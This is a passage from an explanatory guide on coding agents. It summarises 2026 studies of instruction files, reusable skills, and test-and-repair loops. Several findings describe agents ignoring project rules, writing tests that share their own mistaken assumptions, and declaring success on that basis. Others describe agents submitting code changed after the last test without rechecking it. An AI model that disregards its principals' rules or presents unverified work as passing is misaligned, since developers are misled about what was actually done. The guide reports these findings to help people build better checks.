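### Do agents follow the rules?

Agents often follow instruction files, but not reliably enough for rules that must never be broken. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues wrote programs to check whether agents' commits (saved code changes) in real projects followed the projects' instructions. Across 2,053 instructions, average compliance was 59.8%. Agents followed some instructions consistently and others almost never, so the average is a poor guide to whether they will follow any particular rule.

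The wording of instruction files can matter, even though it rarely affects whether code is correct. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the end of the instruction files for 86 of Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks. The rule required the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. The table shows the share of sessions in which every such function had the comment.

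| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment..." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify... without..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never complied. The two open models ran in a different harness from the Claude models, which could partly explain their low scores.

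The direct wording was a good choice for both Claude models, since adding a reason made no real difference for Opus 5 and lowered compliance for Sonnet 5, despite Anthropic's general advice to explain instructions. But the researchers tried only one sentence of each type, so the result may depend on those sentences. A reason can also help an agent handle cases that the rule doesn't mention, which this experiment didn't measure.

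Compliance with the comment rule was much lower than in the endpoint experiment, where a rule in the instruction file raised success from 0 of 120 runs to 117. The endpoint rule decided one choice the agent had to make anyway. The comment rule added an unrelated task for every function, and a single omission counted as failure.

Moving a rule within the file probably won't help much. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested a rule at five positions in a 250-line file, and also tested different file lengths, file arrangements and conflicting instructions. None of these changed compliance, according to Tsuchida and colleagues. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) notes that compliance did decline during longer interactions. A reminder late in a session may therefore be more useful than moving the rule to the top of the file.

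### Code quality after adopting agents

The most favorable evidence for instruction files comes from changes in projects' code over time. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines open-source projects that started using coding agents without having used AI code editors first. It compares how each project's code changed after its first pull request from an agent with how code changed in similar projects that had not adopted agents.

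They then divided the projects by whether the repository contained any configuration for AI tools. This could be an instruction file, but also tool settings, coding standards or skills. Configuration went with smaller increases in complexity and in warnings from automated code checks:

| Change after adopting agents | No configuration | Some configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
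| Code-check warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

The difference in complexity looks large, but it doesn't show that the configuration caused it, mainly because of timing. The researchers recorded whether each project had configuration at the end of the study period. Only 3.8% of the configured projects had added it before the month they adopted agents, so in most cases the files weren't there to guide the agents from the start.

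The projects with configuration also had a median of 174 stars, compared with 55 for the others, and more than four times as many pull requests. Their teams may have reviewed code more carefully or used better models. A team that writes down its coding rules might have kept its code tidier even without them. The researchers argue that the true benefit could be larger than it looks, because some teams may have written rules in response to worsening code. That is also possible, but the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

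The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. The paper tests whether complexity rose within each group, but not whether the two increases differ. A rough calculation from its standard errors, treating the groups as independent, gives a difference of 1.3 standard errors. If the true increases were equal, a difference at least that large would appear nearly one time in five. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues fairly describe their findings as hypothesis-generating.

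### What hidden tests leave out

The studies conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Hidden tests check what a program does, while many instructions cover how the agent should work or how the team wants changes presented. In Zarzycki's census, for example, 36.7% of the files with rules on commit messages required a standard format, and 27.2% of those with rules on pull-request descriptions asked for a test plan. An agent could follow or break these rules without affecting the test results.

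The tasks in Gloaguen and colleagues' study also left little for an instruction file to add. An AI model wrote each task description, with a precise specification for new features. The researchers then edited the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks to remove requirements that the description didn't mention, such as the exact text of an error message. This made the tests fairer, but it also removed some project-specific details that an instruction file might have supplied.

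Detailed task descriptions made a bigger difference than instruction files. When the researchers had a model rewrite SWE-bench Lite's descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's pass rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. The model that rewrote them could see the human fix, so some of the gain may come from hints. The result still suggests that a developer whose requests leave out important facts would do better to improve the requests before writing an instruction file.

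Failure to follow project standards was one reason maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that had passed the tests. An instruction file could plausibly prevent some of these rejections, but none of the studies here asked maintainers to compare code written with and without one.

### What to put in the file

A line is worth including if it applies to many tasks and an agent would probably get something wrong or waste time without it. The evidence best supports these kinds of content:

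- **Commands and tools that are hard to guess.** Agents used `uv` when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.
- **Slow or risky operations.** A warning that tests take 20 minutes can save time on every task that needs testing.
- **Conventions that the code doesn't show.** The task service's rule about string identifiers is an example.
- **Recent changes to a library.** The development server for Next.js, a framework for building websites, adds a warning to some instruction files that its functions may differ from those in the model's training data. A pointer to the current documentation would make such a warning more useful.

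Folder-by-folder overviews are usually unnecessary, as are product descriptions that are already in the documentation. Covering more topics isn't reliably better, either. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) tested instruction files with every combination of five kinds of information, and including all five did not reliably improve the code. But the agents had to rebuild small libraries from the file alone, which is very different from working in an existing project.

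Some rules may help for reasons unrelated to their content. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports that randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules people had selected, and that the only individual rules that improved performance were prohibitions. A better score after adding a rule is therefore weak evidence that the agent needed that rule. Checking whether the mistake it was meant to prevent has stopped is more informative.

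### Common mistakes and vendors' advice

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, collected six common mistakes from 14 articles and guides, then looked for them in the instruction files of 100 popular projects. The table leaves out cases that the researchers rejected as false alarms, so some counts are lower than the paper's headline figures.

| Mistake | Files affected | Example | Better approach |
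|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that a formatter or code checker can enforce | 58 | Indentation and line length | Give the command that runs the tool |
| 200 lines or more | 42 | A file of 1,477 lines | Remove whatever agents can find elsewhere |
| Instructions for rare tasks | 29 | How to add an operating system to a virtual-machine tool | Move them to a guide that loads on demand |
| No changes since the file was created | 24 | A generated file that nobody revised | Review it as the project changes |
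| Contradictory instructions | 16 | Two different folders for new components | Keep one rule |
| Unexplained references | 14 | "See `docs/plugin-reorg.md` for details" | State what the document covers and when to read it |

These are mistakes according to published advice, but the researchers did not test whether they make agents perform worse. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends keeping files under 200 lines because longer files "consume more context and reduce adherence." The experiments on length don't support the claim about adherence, though the longest developer-written file in Gloaguen and colleagues' study had only about 2,000 words.

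Short files are easier for people to maintain, which may be the better reason to keep them short. Of the 16 files with contradictory instructions, 13 had at least 200 lines. Anthropic cautions that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules, so conflicts can make the result unpredictable even if they don't lower average compliance.

Codex's `/init` command prompts the model to summarize the project's structure, while Claude Code's prompts it to give only a high-level overview and not to list parts that are easy to discover. Claude Code's approach fits the evidence better. A developer who uses either command can treat the result as a draft and delete whatever repeats the existing documentation.

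Anthropic also recommends adding to the file when Claude makes the same mistake twice, when a code review shows that it lacked information it needed, or when the developer keeps typing the same correction. This is a sensible way to find what the file is missing, but repeating a rule the agent already had is unlikely to help much. Files also tend to grow through small additions, so it makes sense to remove a rule once the problem behind it is gone.

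*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* reports that vendors recommend hooks for rules that an agent must never break. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set point, such as before a command. The model may not follow an instruction not to delete the production database, but a hook can block a command it detects as dangerous. Restricting the agent's access to the database is safer still, because a hook may not detect every way of deleting it.

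For the task service, this advice removes the overview and the formatting rules from the file. The formatter can handle indentation and line length, and an agent can find the endpoints by listing the folders. What remains is short enough to review in a few seconds:

```text
- Install packages: uv sync
- Run one test file: uv run pytest tests/test_tasks.py
- Format the code before finishing: uv run ruff format
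- Return identifiers as strings, even though some endpoints
  return numbers.
- The full test suite takes 20 minutes. Run only the tests
  for the code you changed.
```

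## Reusable task guides, known as skills

The harness loads an instruction file in every session, so a long procedure needed only once a month is better stored separately as a skill, which the agent opens when a task calls for it. On a benchmark of specialized tasks, human-curated skills raised pass rates by about 17 percentage points. On ordinary software tasks, published skills have made almost no difference or slightly lowered success rates.

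### What a skill contains

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that agents can find and load as needed. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. The only required file is `SKILL.md`, which starts with a name and a description. For the task service, a skill for changing the database might look like this:

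```text
---
name: database-migration
description: Adds, renames or removes database columns. Use when
  a change to app/models.py needs a migration.
---
1. Change the data model in app/models.py.
2. Generate the migration: uv run flask db migrate -m "<summary>"
3. Read the generated file. A renamed column shows up as one
   deleted column and one new column, which would lose the data.
   Replace both lines with op.alter_column(...).
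4. Give any new required column a default for existing rows.
5. On the test database, run: uv run flask db upgrade,
   then uv run flask db downgrade, then upgrade again.
Never edit a migration that is already on the main branch.
```

A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database. Suppose a developer asks the agent to rename the column `completed` to `is_completed`. Without step 3, the agent might accept a generated script that deletes the old column and adds an empty one, erasing the record of which tasks are finished.

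At the start of a session, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each skill. It adds the rest when the agent opens the skill. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi all work this way. Unopened skills therefore use few tokens, so a project can keep many of them. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), however, opening a skill raised the tokens used in a run by 50% on average.

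The agent may also fail to open a skill that it needs. Wang and colleagues found that adding a rule to a skill made agents take the required action more often, but the improvement was only about half as large when the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill. The agent makes that decision from the skill's name and description, so rewriting the procedure can't fix the problem. A developer can avoid it by calling the skill by name, with `/database-migration` in Claude Code or `$database-migration` in Codex.

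### Large gains on specialized tasks

The latest version of SkillsBench, by Li and colleagues, has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each task comes with one or more skills that contributors took from public repositories or based on their own experience. The skills could not contain the answer to the task and were not named in the task instructions. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task using the skills and three without them. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

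One task was to identify flood risks from measurements of US rivers. Without a skill, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the standard method, a probability distribution called Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the function calls for it. With the skill, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could write useful skills for themselves. An agent first studied the task and wrote a skill without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill.

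| Configuration | No skill | Model's own skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills raised results by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while skills the models wrote themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Other sources quote a gain of 16.2 points and a loss of 1.3, which come from the first version of the benchmark.

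The losses don't show that the models' skills were all bad. In 10 of 12 runs that the researchers examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill, so its content can't explain the result. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the run before the agent had solved anything. Other skills did mislead. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model's skill declared that the measurements were in millimeters, and the answer came out wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (The researchers later changed the test to accept millimeters as well, so even this example is debatable.)

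A second experiment on the same 87 tasks, reported in *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. Skills that models wrote before attempting a task changed the pass rate by −4.6 points for GPT-5.5, +2.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −5.7 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Models that could revise a skill after each failure, up to five times, finished 10 to 25 points above the runs with no skill. Some of that gain may come from the retries, because each revision brought another attempt at the same task, while the agent without a skill had only one attempt.

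### Little effect on software tasks

Software engineering was among the fields that gained least in SkillsBench, at 11.6 points. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no gain. They took 98 public software skills and had an AI model write ten tasks for each, set in a real repository and based on what the skill was supposed to teach. They ran every task once with the skill and once without it on four combinations of model and harness (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.6 in two harnesses), which made 3,920 pairs of runs.

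On average, code passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. Four skills had a significant positive effect, two had a significant negative one, and 92 had no significant effect. Testing 98 skills at the usual 5% threshold could produce about five significant results even if no skill had any effect, so most of the six may be due to chance.

The effects of two of the skills look real, because they were large and in the same direction in all four configurations. `asyncio-patterns` lowered the score by 17.0 points, while `viper-configuration`, which covers a Go library for reading program settings, raised it by 17.7 points. All 40 runs with the `viper-configuration` skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without it. The other 20 often wrote their own settings code, which failed checks such as which setting takes priority.

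A relevant skill can also lead a model to disregard part of the request. One task required four reusable workflow files in a folder called `ci/`. A skill for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, included a template that put this kind of file in `.github/workflows/`. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template and failed 14 of the 16 checks because the files were in the wrong folder. Without the skill, it passed all 16.

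### Distraction or bad advice?

In *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026), skills lowered the average share of tasks solved within two attempts for all four models tested. The drops ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, though the smallest, for GPT-5.1, could be due to chance. The study used 31 public web-development skills and 50 projects, each a sequence of 20 tasks. Two people matched the skills to suitable projects, which gave 117 skill-project pairs.

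Using a skill raised token use by between 72% and 394%. The increase should be smaller in normal use, where the agent opens the skill only when needed, because the researchers put the skill's text into every prompt. The 394% figure is also inflated because it comes from DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose runs without a skill often failed early and so used few tokens.

A skill adds advice but also makes the prompt longer, and either could do harm. To separate the two effects, Yang and Fan repeated the runs with an irrelevant skill of almost exactly the same length. If it does as much harm as the matched skill, the extra text is probably distracting the model. If only the matched skill does harm, the problem is more likely to be its advice. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

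| Model | Matched skill, compared with none | Irrelevant skill, compared with none | Matched, compared with irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Extra text accounts for most of Sonnet's loss and all of Qwen's. Length made little difference for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, and Yang and Fan conclude that the content misled these models. The evidence for that is weaker, because the losses due to content are 1.1 and 1.4 points, while Sonnet's average without a skill varied by 4.4 points between repetitions of the same experiment. The control, an irrelevant skill, is also imperfect because it may add bad advice for the project as well as extra text.

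In some individual runs, a skill's content did cause harm. In one project, Sonnet built a form with the heading "Create Blog" and a button with the same label, and the test failed because it found the text twice. Without a skill, Sonnet renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. With a React skill that recommended naming buttons after the action they perform, it chose "Create Blog Post". That still contained "Create Blog", so the test failed again and the project ended.

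This was an easy task, and easy tasks had the most reliable losses, from 4.0 to 10.7 points. Results on harder tasks were too noisy to show a consistent effect.

### Skills for individual developers

A skill can also describe how a particular person likes to work. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) tested such skills using 206 past sessions between 13 developers and coding agents. They held back a fifth of each developer's sessions and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra write skills from the rest. They then replayed the held-back sessions with a simulated developer, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the results out of 100. They repeated this with five random divisions of the sessions.

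Two skill authors and four settings for the agent doing the work gave eight comparisons between a personalized skill and no skill. The personalized skill had the higher average in six, but only one difference was significant (p = 0.031). If personalization had no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. When GPT-6 Astra, the stronger author, wrote the skills, the changes ranged from −0.2 to +3.3 points and none was significant.

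The researchers then compared several kinds of skill, with GPT-5.6 Sol as both author and agent:

| Skill supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| The developer's own | 67.6 |
| Another developer's | 67.8 |
| A generic one, drawn from all 13 developers | 68.4 |

The generic skill did best and was the only one significantly better than no skill (p = 0.003), though its lead over the personalized skill wasn't significant (p = 0.39). Another developer's skill worked as well as the developer's own, so the benefit probably came from ordinary good practice rather than personal preference. Personalization looked more promising for tasks with at least six related past sessions, where the developer's own skill added about 10 points compared with no skill, but that result comes from only 12 tasks.

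### Why the results disagree

Skills produced a gain of 16.6 points in SkillsBench but only 0.3 in SWE-Skills-Bench, a large difference even allowing for their different scoring methods. The best-supported explanation is that skills help when they supply a procedure the agent wouldn't otherwise follow. In SkillsBench, the gain was 28.8 points in natural science, compared with 11.6 in software and 9.7 in mathematics and optimization, where models already know more of the methods.

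The same pattern appears in the software study. A skill for the testing tool Vitest raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 41 points in Codex, largely because the agent began installing the tool and running the tests. It did so on all ten tasks with the skill, but on only four without it. The other three configurations already installed the tool nearly every time, and the skill had no significant effect on them. Wang and colleagues likewise found that new rules changed behavior mainly when they named a command or path that the skill had not already mentioned.

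Task selection also affects the results. SkillsBench accepted only tasks that skills made significantly easier, and reviewers rejected those where skills made no measurable difference. It is therefore a good test of what a well-chosen skill can do, but its results overstate the benefit a developer should expect from installing one. Han and colleagues' tasks also matched their skills, since a model wrote them from the skills' text, but nobody checked that an agent needed the skill to do them. Matching a skill to a task's topic is evidently not enough to make the skill useful.

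*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fit more directly by changing the skill while keeping the tasks the same. It used the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill, and found alternatives among 37,596 skills from public marketplaces. The table shows successful runs out of 69 for each configuration, converted from the paper's pass rates.

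| Skill supplied | GPT-5.5, Codex | DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenClaw | Qwen3.5 27B, OpenCode | Total of 207 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | 12 | 57 |
| The benchmark's own | 34 | 31 | 13 | 78 |
| Marketplace, most relevant | 29 | 28 | 10 | 67 |
| Marketplace, best coverage of the task's steps | 32 | 31 | 14 | 77 |

The most relevant marketplace skill improved results about half as much as the benchmark's own skill. Choosing skills by the steps they covered instead of their general relevance closed nearly all of that gap. For a task that involved cleaning up laboratory results, the top-ranked skill could convert units only if someone specified which units the data used. A lower-ranked skill also explained how to detect wrong units and remove incomplete records. Cheng and colleagues devised this selection method after seeing how the candidate skills differed on these tasks, so it may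 work less well on others.

Differences in who wrote the skills can't explain the disagreement between the benchmarks. Both of the unfavorable software studies used published skills, not ones that the tested models had written for themselves. Authorship may explain part of the contrast within SkillsBench, but unopened skills and interrupted runs contributed too. A model also wrote the generic skill that helped in the personalization study. Generated instruction files, however, had no significant effect on success, so a model's draft is at best a starting point.

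There is only limited evidence that skill length explains the gap between the benchmarks. In SkillsBench, the longest skills added only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 and 21.5 for the two shortest groups. But the longest group covered just five tasks, and the groups contained different tasks. In the equal-length control, irrelevant text lowered performance by at most 3.5 points, far less than the gap between the benchmarks.

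Nearly all of these results could be worse in everyday use. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that researchers usually hand-pick the right skill for the task. In practice, an agent chooses from whatever skills someone has installed, and it may choose poorly.

### Deciding what to write down

Before writing a skill, a developer can give the agent a typical task without the skill and note which steps it omits or gets wrong. Those steps belong in the skill. For the task service, a trial migration would show whether the agent notices that a renamed column is about to lose its data. If the agent notices, step 3 is unnecessary.

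Prohibitions are often worth including in a skill. Yang and Fan removed parts of four helpful skills and found that the lists of things to avoid had the most reliable benefit. Example code took up much more space and helped the weaker models, but it made Sonnet perform worse. With an unfamiliar library, though, the model may need an example just to call it correctly.

A skill should also leave room for another method. The skills for one SkillsBench task, scheduling exams, favored integer programming, an exact but demanding technique. DeepSeek V4 Flash in Codex passed all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time on all three with them. GPT-5.5 had trouble with the same technique in one run, switched to a simpler method that the task allowed, and passed. Instructions on when to give up on the preferred method might have helped DeepSeek switch too. It is also safer for a skill to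 give a file location as a default and note that the request takes priority.

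## Testing, retrying and reviewing instead of prompting more

A developer can send a short request, check the result and have the assistant correct whatever is wrong, instead of perfecting the request first. In two direct comparisons, giving feedback after a vague or gradual request produced better software than a single attempt from a full specification. The approach depends on a check that isn't based on the same misunderstanding as the assistant's work, and reviewing the results takes time.

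### What each check catches

Suppose the developer asks for the task endpoint in one sentence. Each way of checking the result catches different errors:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | Invalid syntax, misspelled names, values that conflict with a declared type | A numeric identifier, if no declaration requires a string |
| Existing tests | Damage to features that already worked | Most mistakes in the new endpoint |
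| New tests | Wrong behavior in the cases they cover | Cases that nobody thought of |
| Second attempt | A slip the model makes only sometimes | A misreading the model repeats |
| Human review | Unwritten rules, needless code, the wrong feature | Bugs that are hard to see by reading |

Some checks also give the assistant more information for fixing its code. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on short Python problems, with up to four rounds of repair. After each failure, the model received its own code and the error message. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of failures caused by undefined names and 66% of those caused by invalid syntax, but only 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error identifies the faulty word, but when the answer is wrong, the model has to work out which step of its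 logic failed.

### When another attempt helps

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail.

| Chance per attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% |
| 40% | 64% | 78% | 92% |
| 80% | 96% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

One of the formula's two conditions is that attempts fail independently, so using a model's average pass rate as p is risky. Suppose a model solves the same half of its tasks on every attempt and never solves the other half. Its pass rate is 50%, so the formula gives 87.5% after three attempts, but the actual rate stays at 50%.

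Real results fall between these extremes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request started a new session on the code left by the previous one, and the agent never learned whether its work had passed the hidden tests. Ten models attempted every chain eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of chains per attempt. The formula predicts that it would complete over 99.9% at least once in eight attempts, but it completed 83.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 45.2% per attempt and 60.0% at least once in eight attempts, compared with a predicted 99%.

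Repeated runs of one task tend to agree, as Mehta's five-run experiment showed earlier and *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) also found. Switching models may help more than rerunning the same one. In TensorBench, Yan and Kjolstad found that at least one of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed 84.4% of tasks, 19.6 percentage points more than Opus 4.7 alone. That is close to the 85.5% expected if the two models failed independently. But models don't always fail independently. All ten models failed on 16% of Cuadron and Gupta's chains on the first attempt, when independent failures would have produced fewer than one such chain.

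The other condition is that there is a way to recognize the correct attempt. *RoboVerify* (2026), which applies the same formula to robots, shows that picking an attempt at random leaves the success rate at p, however many attempts there are. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) explains that an imperfect check is better than a random choice but limits how high the success rate can go.

Suppose 40% of attempts are correct, and the tests accept every correct attempt and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 40 correct and 30 wrong ones pass, so an accepted attempt has a 57% chance of being correct. More retries can't raise that figure. If the tests rejected every wrong attempt, five attempts would produce at least one correct, accepted result 92% of the time.

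### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

Agents often write tests for their own code and stop when those tests pass. In TensorBench, 48 of Claude Opus 4.7's 70 failed attempts (68.6%) passed at least 90% of the tests the agent had written. Yan and Kjolstad call these near misses. In 19 of GPT-5.5's 82 failures, every new test passed, but the change broke an existing test in the project.

The 68.6% figure needs careful interpretation because the agents were instructed not to run the test suite, so they couldn't use failing tests to fix their code as they normally would. TensorBench also has no hidden tests, so if the code and its new tests share a mistake, the attempt counts as a pass. The benchmark can't measure how often this happens.

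The task endpoint shows how it can happen. The developer needs the identifier as the string `"1"`, but the agent assumes a number, returns one and writes this test:

```python
def test_get_task_returns_id(client):
    response = client.get("/projects/1/tasks/1")
    assert response.json["id"] == 1
```

The test passes because it rests on the same assumption as the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* compares this to a common-mode failure in engineering, where two parts built from the same faulty interpretation fail together. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent works from the request without reading the first agent's code, tests or explanation. Even then, two copies of one model may misread the request in the same way.

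A passing test can be weak evidence that code works if the same agent wrote both. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's tests passing also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. The share was 24.5% when an earlier stage had failed. The agents' tests also did little to separate good attempts from bad ones. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% of those that ended with the agent's tests passing also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that ended with the agent's tests failing.

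*TDD-Agent* (2026) likewise found that most of the agent's failed solutions passed its own tests but failed the project's. Running tests more often isn't a sign of success either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents ran their new tests an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on those they solved, probably because harder issues took more tries.

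Agents also test the wrong part of the program. In 75.3% of the failed runs in Feng and colleagues' study of evolving requirements, the agent either skipped the steps a user would take or tested a stand-in for them. For instance, an internal function might pass its test while the live endpoint still ran the old code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which covers engineering simulations, reports 15 failed submissions in which agents changed their code after the last test and never checked the final version.

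For the task endpoint, a better test is to run the program that will call it. That program's expectations don't come from the agent.

### What each round of repair adds

Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, measured round-by-round repair of security flaws in AI-written web applications. In each round, ChatGPT-5 wrote a report on a flaw and then a patch. Tests checked that the application still worked and that known attacks on it failed. The table counts the cases that had met both conditions by the end of each round.

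| What the model had to repair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known flaw, with the relevant files (20 cases) | 17 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| The code for one requirement (15 cases) | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| A whole application (3 cases) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Most successful repairs came in the first round, and narrower repairs succeeded more often. The comparison between rows doesn't isolate the effect of scope, because the model also received a working attack to study in the 20 narrow cases. The experiment is also small, so two late successes don't establish that a fourth round is generally worthwhile.

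Both kinds of test were necessary. After the second round on the PHP application, the attacks no longer worked, but the features had also stopped working, and a broken application can resist an attack simply because the attacker can't use it.

Arimbur's larger experiment had a similar pattern. On 257 basic Python problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate rose from 63.8% to 86.8% after one repair and 91.8% after two, but only to 93.8% after four. Across models, the first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. The models were given errors from the same tests that scored them, so these gains apply to developers who already have good tests. The right number of rounds also depends on the tool. In *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), one tool barely improved after its first repair, while two others were still improving at the third.

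With up to five attempts at each problem, Llama 3.3 70B solved more HumanEval problems by repairing its failed code (93.3%) than by starting afresh each time (90.9%). The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts (79.9%, compared with 76.8% for repair). Arimbur reports that repair always used fewer tokens, but that comparison is unfair because repair stopped at the first success, whereas the other method always generated five solutions.

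The content of the feedback matters more than the number of rounds. Cuadron and Gupta told models only that verification had failed, then gave them one chance to repair the code. Doing this after every failed request raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. However, the share of chains in which repairs broke working features rose by 3 to 9 points.

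Two of the models received the bare rejection repeatedly, for up to eight rounds. The share of failures repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59%, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. A single message naming the failing tests repaired about as many failures as three bare rejections. Restarting the agent on the same code without any message didn't help.

Fixing mistakes early also helps later requests succeed. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code, partly because difficult requests come in clusters. But the same requests still failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from broken code than when they started from the human developers' code. After a successful repair, the next request did as well as if the mistake had never happened. Models wrote the requests from the hidden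 tests, so some failures may be due to unclear wording, although three models checked each request against its tests.

### A longer request or another round of feedback?

*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed prompting with feedback from testing on 50 web applications. In one condition, the agent received a full specification and had one attempt. In the other, it started from a vague request, such as a shopping site with a product list and a cart. An AI model then tried the site in a browser, and the agent received a report of what had failed. The table shows the share of checks passed in Claude Code, weighted by difficulty.

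| Model | Full specification, one attempt | Vague request, first attempt | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1% | 55.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 49.7% | 80.3% | 88.1% |
| GLM-5 | 50.1% | 40.8% | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.8% | 41.3% | 60.4% | 70.1% |

Agents given the full specification scored higher at first, but agents without it scored higher still after one round of feedback. That feedback was unusually good because it came from the same checks that produced the score, and those checks were based on the full specification. It therefore gave the agents many of the missing requirements, along with a list of what to fix. A real developer would have to notice each failure. Wang and colleagues also didn't test a full specification followed by feedback, which might have done best.

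Feng and colleagues found a similar ranking. The agent completed 40.3% of tasks when it received all the requirements at once, 51.6% when a simulated user introduced them gradually, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. Reporting failures increased token use by 47.2%, and the user sent an average of 2.35 corrections per task on top of the new requests. The gradual approach also had a small advantage because the simulated user checked the software before each new request and asked only for what was still missing.

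Feedback can't fully replace relevant context in the prompt, however. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, a 2026 paper on adding error handling to existing code, tested Qwen2.5-Coder 32B with up to four rounds of repair, using either a basic prompt or one with more relevant context. Results improved with both prompts, mostly in the first round, but the basic prompt still finished 11.75 points behind on the main set of tasks. Compiler and test errors could show the model that something was wrong without giving it the facts it needed to fix the problem.

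Coding agents can fail more often as a session goes on. In Shen, Chen and colleagues' *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents' overall pass rate fell below half its first-round level by the fifth round. Each round added requirements while the old ones still applied, so the result doesn't show what happens when a user repeats one correction, but it suggests rerunning the earlier tests after every change.

These results support using a short request when the developer can see what is wrong, as with a web page, and a fuller one when a mistake would be hard to notice or undo, as with the rule that keeps email addresses out of the task export.

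### How developers divide their effort

Developers have described how they apply these ideas, but from experience rather than measurement. They disagree about where a person's time is best spent.

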